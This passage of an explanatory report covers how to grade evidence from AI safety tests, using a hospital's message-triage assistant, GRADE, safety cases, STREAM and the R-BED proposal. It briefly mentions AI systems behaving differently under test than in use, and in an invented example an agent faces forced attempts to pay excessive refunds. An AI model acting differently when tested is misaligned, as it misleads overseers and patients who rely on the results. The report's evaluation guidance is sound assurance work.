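In the United States, the companies' main joint commitment is voluntary. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as support for this commitment. Evaluators still have no uniform rules and often have much less power than the companies they assess.

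The EU's code of practice is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, Appendix 3 of the code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own tests. There are two exemptions:

1. The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already met the code's conditions for comparison.
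2. The company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on minor variants, but it depends on a comparison that the developer makes. The second is realistic while there are few evaluators. Under either exemption, a developer can comply with the code even if no outsider has tested the model, so a buyer should ask whether the developer used one.

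Another standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are testing. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

### An outside test for the hospital

These rules and pledges concern the companies that build leading models, so the hospital would have to arrange its own outside test of the message sorter. A team from another hospital could measure the miss rate with only black-box access, the configuration record and enough time.

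The outside team should choose new messages from the inbox and have its own clinicians label them. A program can then check the system's log for flags. If the team borrowed the developers' templates or AI grader, it would lose much of its technical independence.

The hospital should pay for the test, though this doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because the managers who bought the assistant may want to hear that they chose well. The team should therefore send its report, whatever the result, directly to the people responsible for patient safety.

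If the team found no misses in 300 independent messages, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.99%, the same as for the developers' test. But the result would be much stronger evidence, because the hospital would no longer have to rely on the developers' templates, labels, grader or account of what happened. The hospital shouldn't combine the two sets of passes to get a smaller bound, because the developers' messages don't represent its inbox.

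Now suppose the team reports nine misses. The developers should have a chance to correct factual errors, and perhaps the clinicians agree on review that four of the nine messages weren't urgent. That leaves five misses in 296 messages, or 1.7%. If the assistant missed only 1 in 1,000, the chance of five or more misses would be about 1 in 70,000. The test would therefore still refute the developers' claim after the outside team's mistakes were corrected.

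The hospital should agree on the team's right to report before the test begins. If its contract with the developers bars publication of the results without their consent, the developers could keep those five misses from every other hospital that uses the assistant.

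## Grade the evidence and decide what it supports

The hospital now knows something about each of the eight assumptions behind the developers' claim, and some have much weaker support than others. The hospital has to judge how much these weaknesses matter together to decide whether to rely on the assistant.

### Why doubt matters more as claims grow stronger

Suppose a manager is 95% sure that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages. Her worst-case estimate of the chance that it misses the next one is still 5.1%.

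Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, explain why. Let *p* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − *x*, the claim is true and the system fails at a rate of at most *p*. With probability *x*, the claim is false, and the manager hasn't ruled out a system that always fails. The worst-case chance of failure on the next case is therefore

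(1 − *x*) × *p* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *p* − *xp*.

With *x* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.001, this comes to 5.1%. Nearly all of it is doubt, which is fifty times the claimed rate. If the developers claimed 1 miss in a million and the manager was still 95% sure, the figure would fall only to 5.0%. To bring it down to 0.1%, she would have to be 99.91% sure of a claim of 1 miss in 10,000.

Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too cautious to be useful by itself, since a false claim rarely means that a system always fails. In a later paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace constant failure with the worst rate the assessor finds believable, *q*:

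(1 − *x*) × *p* + *x* × *q*.

In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The highest expected failure rate consistent with those beliefs is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. If the hospital's manager is certain that the assistant misses no more than 5% of urgent messages, her worst-case expected miss rate falls from 5.1% to about 0.35%, or about 50 missed messages a year, compared with 15 under the developers' claim.

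This much doubt is realistic even after careful work. The 2024 paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong safety assessments. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses supporting safety claims are often wrong, and he is not talking about dishonesty.

Clean results from sound tests can reduce the doubt quickly. The 2011 paper considers an expert who is 95% sure that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. The worst-case chance of failure falls from 5.05% before testing to 0.09% after 50 clean cases, because a system that failed often would probably have failed at least once. But the calculation assumes that the cases match actual use and that the grader never overlooks a failure.

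More tests of the same kind can't confirm those assumptions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developers' grader is broken and can't recognise any misses, and that the assistant really misses 1 message in 1,000. A working grader would find no misses in 300 messages 74% of the time, and a broken one would never find any. After 300 clean results, the chance that the grader is broken is therefore 6.6%. After 2,995, it is 51%. If the assistant misses only 1 message in 10,000, the chance after 2,995 clean results is just 6.6%. The results can't show whether the assistant is very good or the grader is broken, but testing the grader on ten planted misses could show within minutes whether it works.

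### How medicine marks evidence down

Medical guideline writers face a similar problem when they judge studies of a treatment. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Assessors then take off one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds. Each kind has a rough equivalent in AI testing:

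| Reason to mark down | Example in medicine | Equivalent in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors who judged the outcome knew which patients had the drug | An unchecked grader, leaked test cases or testers who profit from a pass |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | Repeated runs or different teams disagree |
| Indirectness | The trial's patients were much younger than those who will take the drug | Unrepresentative cases, a different configuration or different behaviour in tests |
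| Imprecision | The trial was small, so the interval is wide | Too few independent cases |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable trials stay unpublished | The developers report only their best variant |

A trial in much younger patients might lose one level for indirectness and another for imprecision, which would take it from high to low. Assessors can also raise the grade of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large.

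Under GRADE, a panel judges the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. It can suggest a cheap and harmless treatment on weak evidence, as long as it says the evidence is weak. The hospital could likewise let the assistant highlight messages that nurses read anyway.

GRADE depends on judgement, since two assessors may disagree about whether a flaw should lower the grade by one level or two. But they must write down which flaw they mean, so others can see where they disagree. Medicine also has an agreed starting grade for randomised trials, while AI testing has no equivalent.

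### Four ways to combine the factors

The simplest method is a *weighted average*. The hospital scores each factor and averages the scores, giving more weight to the important ones. The average uses all the information and rises with every improvement, which may be enough for choosing which of six products to examine first. But it is misleading as a grade for a claim that needs every factor. With equal weights, a test that scores 9 out of 10 on seven factors and 0 on the eighth averages 7.9, even if the zero means that the developers tested a different model.

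The hospital could instead *cap the grade at the weakest factor*. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for building safety arguments, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommends about the same high level of confidence in every part. A cap follows that logic and shows which factor to improve next. But it can't distinguish a test with one weak factor from one with eight, and it doesn't account for how small doubts add up. If the hospital is 90% sure of each of eight independent assumptions, it should be only 43% sure that all eight hold (0.9^8).

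A *safety case*, which is an assurance case about safety, breaks its main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Readers can then see where the argument depends on a weak assumption, and the writers can add a second argument where the first might fail. Like a second test, a second argument helps most if it would fail for different reasons than the first.

Safety cases take a lot of work, and it is hard to attach credible numbers to them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the Assurance 2.0 method to a fragment of an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment were necessary, so to be 95% confident in the whole, an assessor would have to be 99.3% confident in each. Multiplying the seven confidences gives this figure if the components are independent.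 Adding the seven doubts gives almost the same figure (5% / 7 ≈ 0.7% each) and ensures at least 95% confidence in the whole even if they aren't.

Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and a full safety case would have many more components. They tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. They argue that this process is easier to reproduce than a human panel's, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. They also think that trying to estimate the probabilities improves a safety case even when the numbers are hard to defend.

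A *Bayesian model* expresses the doubts as probabilities and updates them as results arrive. The calculation about the blind grader was a small example. It showed that a longer clean record can make a faulty grader more likely, which the other methods would miss. Such models can also include doubt about their assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does this for the assumption that test results are independent. The weakness is that someone has to supply the starting probabilities. If the hospital can't say whether the chance of a blind grader is 1% or 20%, the model's answer will look more precise than its inputs.

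For most buyers, the cap is probably the best starting point, with three adjustments. The hospital should apply it only to factors the claim depends on. It should lower the overall grade by one level if most of the factors only just reach that grade, because the doubts add up. The cap should apply only to favourable results. If clinicians confirm that the assistant missed a message about chest pain, the miss counts against that version even if the developers wrote the message and ran the test only once.

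### A proposed grading table

The table below is a proposal based on the sources in this and earlier sections. It is not a standard, and nobody has tested whether its grades predict how systems behave. Several entries follow practices listed in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that had not completed peer review. These practices include showing that test data did not leak into training, consulting subject experts, and recording how the test setting differs from the real one. The entry on the number of cases uses a rule from R-BED, the framework discussed at the end of this section.

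| Factor | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right measure and correct scoring | A written definition of failure, and people have read a sample of the results | Two experts label the cases separately, and planted failures show how many the grader catches | As for moderate, with the grader's errors included in the bound and evidence that simple shortcuts fail the test |
| Unseen data | The developers state that they kept the cases out of training and tuning | A search or probe also finds no copies | Outsiders collected the cases after the developers fixed the configuration, and kept them private |
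| Representative cases | The cases include the main kinds of input | The mix matches use, or the testers weight the results by group | A random sample from use, with extra cases for rare and severe groups |
| Same behaviour in tests and use | Messages, accounts and tools resemble the real ones | A paired comparison of test and ordinary conditions finds no important difference | Results from live use, such as a silent trial, agree with the test |
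| Enough cases | The observed failure rate is within the tolerable rate | The upper bound is within the tolerable rate at 80% confidence | The upper bound is within the tolerable rate at 95% confidence, for severe groups too, after allowing for related cases |
| Repeatable result | One complete run, with every case accounted for | Several runs, with the variation reported | Another team also reproduces the result |
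| Same configuration | The report names the version, and any known differences are small | Model, prompts and safeguards match those in use | Every recorded part matches, and the result has an expiry date |
| Independent testers | The developers tested the system and describe their method | A separate team chose the cases and could report bad results | Outsiders with no stake had enough access and could publish their findings and limits |

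Evidence that doesn't reach the "low" column gets a grade of "very low". The 80% level for "moderate" is arbitrary. At that level, a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs 1,609 clean results, compared with 2,995 at 95%.

### How the harm sets the level needed

The same evidence can justify one use of a system but not another. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, tell organisations to act only if their confidence exceeds a threshold, and to set that threshold in advance. The threshold should depend on how much the decision matters and on whether one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

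A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose relying on the assistant brings a benefit *B* if the claim is true and a loss *L* if it is false. With confidence *c* in the claim, relying on it is worthwhile on average if *c* × *B* is greater than (1 − *c*) × *L*, which means

*c* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

The hospital needs more than 50% confidence if the loss would be as large as the benefit, more than 95% if the loss would be 19 times as large, and more than 99% if it would be 99 times as large. The formula requires a common scale for benefits and losses, and there may be no acceptable scale for comparing saved staff time with patients' deaths.

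Errors can be frequent without being severe. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* reports a study of 100 GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits. Reviewers found invented content in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, but rated the average potential harm as low. An average can hide a few dangerous cases, so the hospital should set a separate required level of confidence for each kind of message. Moderate confidence might be enough for repeat prescription requests, where a nurse can correct a delay the next day. The hospital should require high confidence for messages about chest pain or suicidal thoughts, where the harm may be permanent.

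A decision that the hospital can reverse also needs less evidence than one it can't. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe introducing new safety-critical systems cautiously, in small numbers and with monitoring, as a way to build confidence from experience. This can be slow. An assessor who is 80% sure of a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would need about 1,000 uses without an accident to bring the worst-case figure down to 1 in 10,000. The hospital could use the assistant for one clinic while staff continue to read every message, and stop if the assistant misses too many.

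Some industries have standards that specify how much assurance each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues give examples for cars and aircraft software, and note that leading AI models had no equivalent in 2025. Developers, who gain from an early release, therefore have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### Grading the hospital's evidence

The hospital can now grade the brochure's figure of no misses in 300 urgent messages. The second row assumes, as before, that the developers used half of the templates to adjust the prompt.

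| Factor | What the hospital knows | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Right measure and correct scoring | An AI grader found no misses, and the developers report no check by clinicians | Very low |
| Unseen data | The developers adjusted the prompt on 30 of the 60 templates | Very low |
| Representative cases | 5% of the test messages were dictated or translated, compared with 30% in use | Low |
| Same behaviour in tests and use | Nobody has compared the two | Very low |
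| Enough cases | No recorded misses, but a bound of between 0.99% and 4.9% | Low |
| Repeatable result | One run | Low |
| Same configuration | The developers changed the underlying model after the test | Very low |
| Independent testers | The developers wrote, labelled and ran the test | Low |

The overall grade is very low. The change of model would be enough for that by itself.

The weaknesses also make one another worse. If only the 30 unused templates count as unseen, and the five wordings of each count as one case, the developers have 30 independent tests. The bound for 30 clean results is 9.5%, or about 1,390 missed messages a year. Even this figure applies only to the March version and to the developers' mix of messages.

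The evidence supports a much narrower claim, that an AI grader found no misses in March when an earlier version of the assistant handled 300 messages written by its developers. That might justify a trial of the assistant, but it doesn't justify letting unflagged messages wait until Monday.

### The cheapest evidence to collect next

Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by their effect on confidence and on the logic of the argument, how likely they are to prove justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve them. On that basis, the hospital shouldn't spend much time repairing the March test. In order of how much each would change, the cheapest useful steps are:

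1. *Run the current version on 300 recent urgent messages from the hospital's own inbox.* The messages take seven and a half days to arrive, and the assistant can process them in five minutes. Two clinicians would need about ten hours in total to label them, plus time to check messages that staff had treated as routine. This step would improve the grades for scoring, unseen data, representativeness, configuration and independence all at once. Two misses would count strongly against the developers' claim, because an assistant that missed 1 in 1,000 would miss two or more only 3.7% of the time.
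2. *Add 60 older messages about suicidal thoughts.* If these make up 2% of urgent messages, the first step would include only about six, and six clean results give a bound of 39%. With 60 clean results, the bound for that group would be 4.9%.
3. *Run the messages twice more.* This takes about ten minutes and could reveal messages that the assistant catches only some of the time.
4. *Send 50 of the messages through both the test account and the patient portal.* This would show whether the test conditions affect the assistant.
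5. *Ask the developers how many variants they tested, which templates they used for tuning and how they checked the grader.* An email costs almost nothing, but the answers concern a version that the hospital doesn't use.

If the first step produced no misses and the messages were independent, it would support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100. None of these steps could support the claim of 1 in 1,000, which would take about 75 days of urgent messages. The hospital should decide whether it needs a rate that low before starting such a long trial.

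### What a report must contain

Readers can grade a test only if the report gives them enough information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

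| Group | Examples of what the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability and the danger that the test concerns, and a sample question with its answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number of items, how the testers made and checked the scoring rules, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and how the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance |
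| Model performance | Average and best results, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Baseline | How people performed and how the testers recruited them, or why no human comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, and any notable disagreement about it |

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The information has to appear in the report itself, because readers might otherwise miss it. Developers can leave out dangerous details if they share them with an independent body and include its statement in the report.

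One criterion covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose those scores in advance. A test can be good at ruling out an ability but poor at showing that a model has it. In a hypothetical multiple-choice quiz on laboratory work, beginners score 60%. A model's score below 60% would be strong evidence that it lacks expert skill, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, because the quiz is easier than real laboratory work.

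STREAM measures the quality of the report, not of the test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report on a badly flawed test can meet the standard, as long as it includes enough detail for readers to find the flaws. The summary checklist has no separate question about contamination or the testers' financial interests, so a buyer should add questions about both.

The hospital could use most of the list with small changes. The brochure's single line gives the number of messages and the result, so it would satisfy perhaps two of the 28 criteria. It doesn't name the version that the developers tested.

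### What a decision-maker can conclude

Reynolds's three labels from the first section also apply to the evidence as a whole. A claim can be supported within stated limits, refuted or unresolved, and the decision-maker needs to know what to do in each case.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that organisations write a *Validity Case* for every claim that affects how they treat people. It states the claim, the evidence for it, what could undermine it, why it applies in this setting and what use it justifies. It also names who must answer a challenge and says when the organisation must stop relying on the claim. An assessor can reach four findings, each with its own response:

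- *The claim has no clear meaning.* The organisation rewrites it or withdraws it.
- *The evidence is insufficient.* The organisation collects more, narrows the use or doesn't rely on the claim.
- *The evidence supports a limited use.* The organisation permits only that use and monitors it. For example, evidence that a system can draft messages for a clinician to review doesn't show that it can safely advise patients alone.
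- *The evidence contradicts the claim.* The organisation suspends the affected use, finds out how far the problem extends and reconsiders past decisions.

If the hospital refuted the developers' claim, the last response would be to review the messages that the assistant hadn't flagged, since some patients might still be waiting for a reply. The Validity Case is itself untested, and according to the paper, a completed template alone provides no assurance.

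An unresolved claim doesn't always prevent a decision. The paper suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. For example, if nurses read every message promptly anyway, the hospital may be willing to use the assistant whether the miss rate is 0.1% or 5%.

A weaker claim can sometimes be enough, as it was for the software designed to shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. According to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, the software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be adequate, partly because a simpler backup system without software could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and later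 tests under representative conditions supported the revised figure with high confidence.

The hospital's nurses could be a backup of the same kind. If the assistant missed 1 urgent message in 100 and nurses caught nine in ten of those, the two together would miss 1 in 1,000. The hospital would have to measure how often nurses catch the messages the assistant actually misses, because they may find the same messages difficult or read less carefully once they trust the assistant's flags.

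### R-BED, an untested proposal

R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), which Srivastava published in November 2026, combines many of these ideas into one procedure. It records the test result, the status of each claim and the decision separately, so that passing a test doesn't automatically permit use of the system. It doesn't produce an overall score.

A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper bound of the interval for that rate is no higher than a threshold set before the test. In an invented example, the threshold is 10%, and a customer-service agent completes none of 25 forced attempts to pay an excessive refund. The upper bound of the 95% interval is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. After the developers add a check outside the model, the agent completes none of 60 attempts. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, and the claim is supported for that version and those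 conditions. The agent still gets only a limited pilot, because there is no evidence from realistic use for another claim, that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

Srivastava applies stricter rules if the possible harm is severe or irreversible, and a safeguard doesn't lower that classification. Three of the rules would affect the hospital directly:

- The hospital couldn't fully deploy the assistant while the claim about missed urgent messages is unresolved.
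- It could allow restricted use only if a safeguard outside the model, with evidence that it works, kept missed messages from harming patients. Limiting the assistant to 5% of messages wouldn't be enough, because those patients would face the same danger.
- It couldn't rely only on evidence from the team that built the assistant.

Nurses who read every message might be such a safeguard, but R-BED credits human checks only after someone has measured how well they catch deliberately planted errors at a realistic workload. For severe harms, that measurement can't come only from the team that runs the system.

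The procedure is precise enough for others to test, but nobody has done so. Srivastava lists seven open hypotheses, including whether reviewers would agree on the status of a claim and whether the rules would block bad decisions without blocking too many good ones. He worked alone, and his only full example is invented. He acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.
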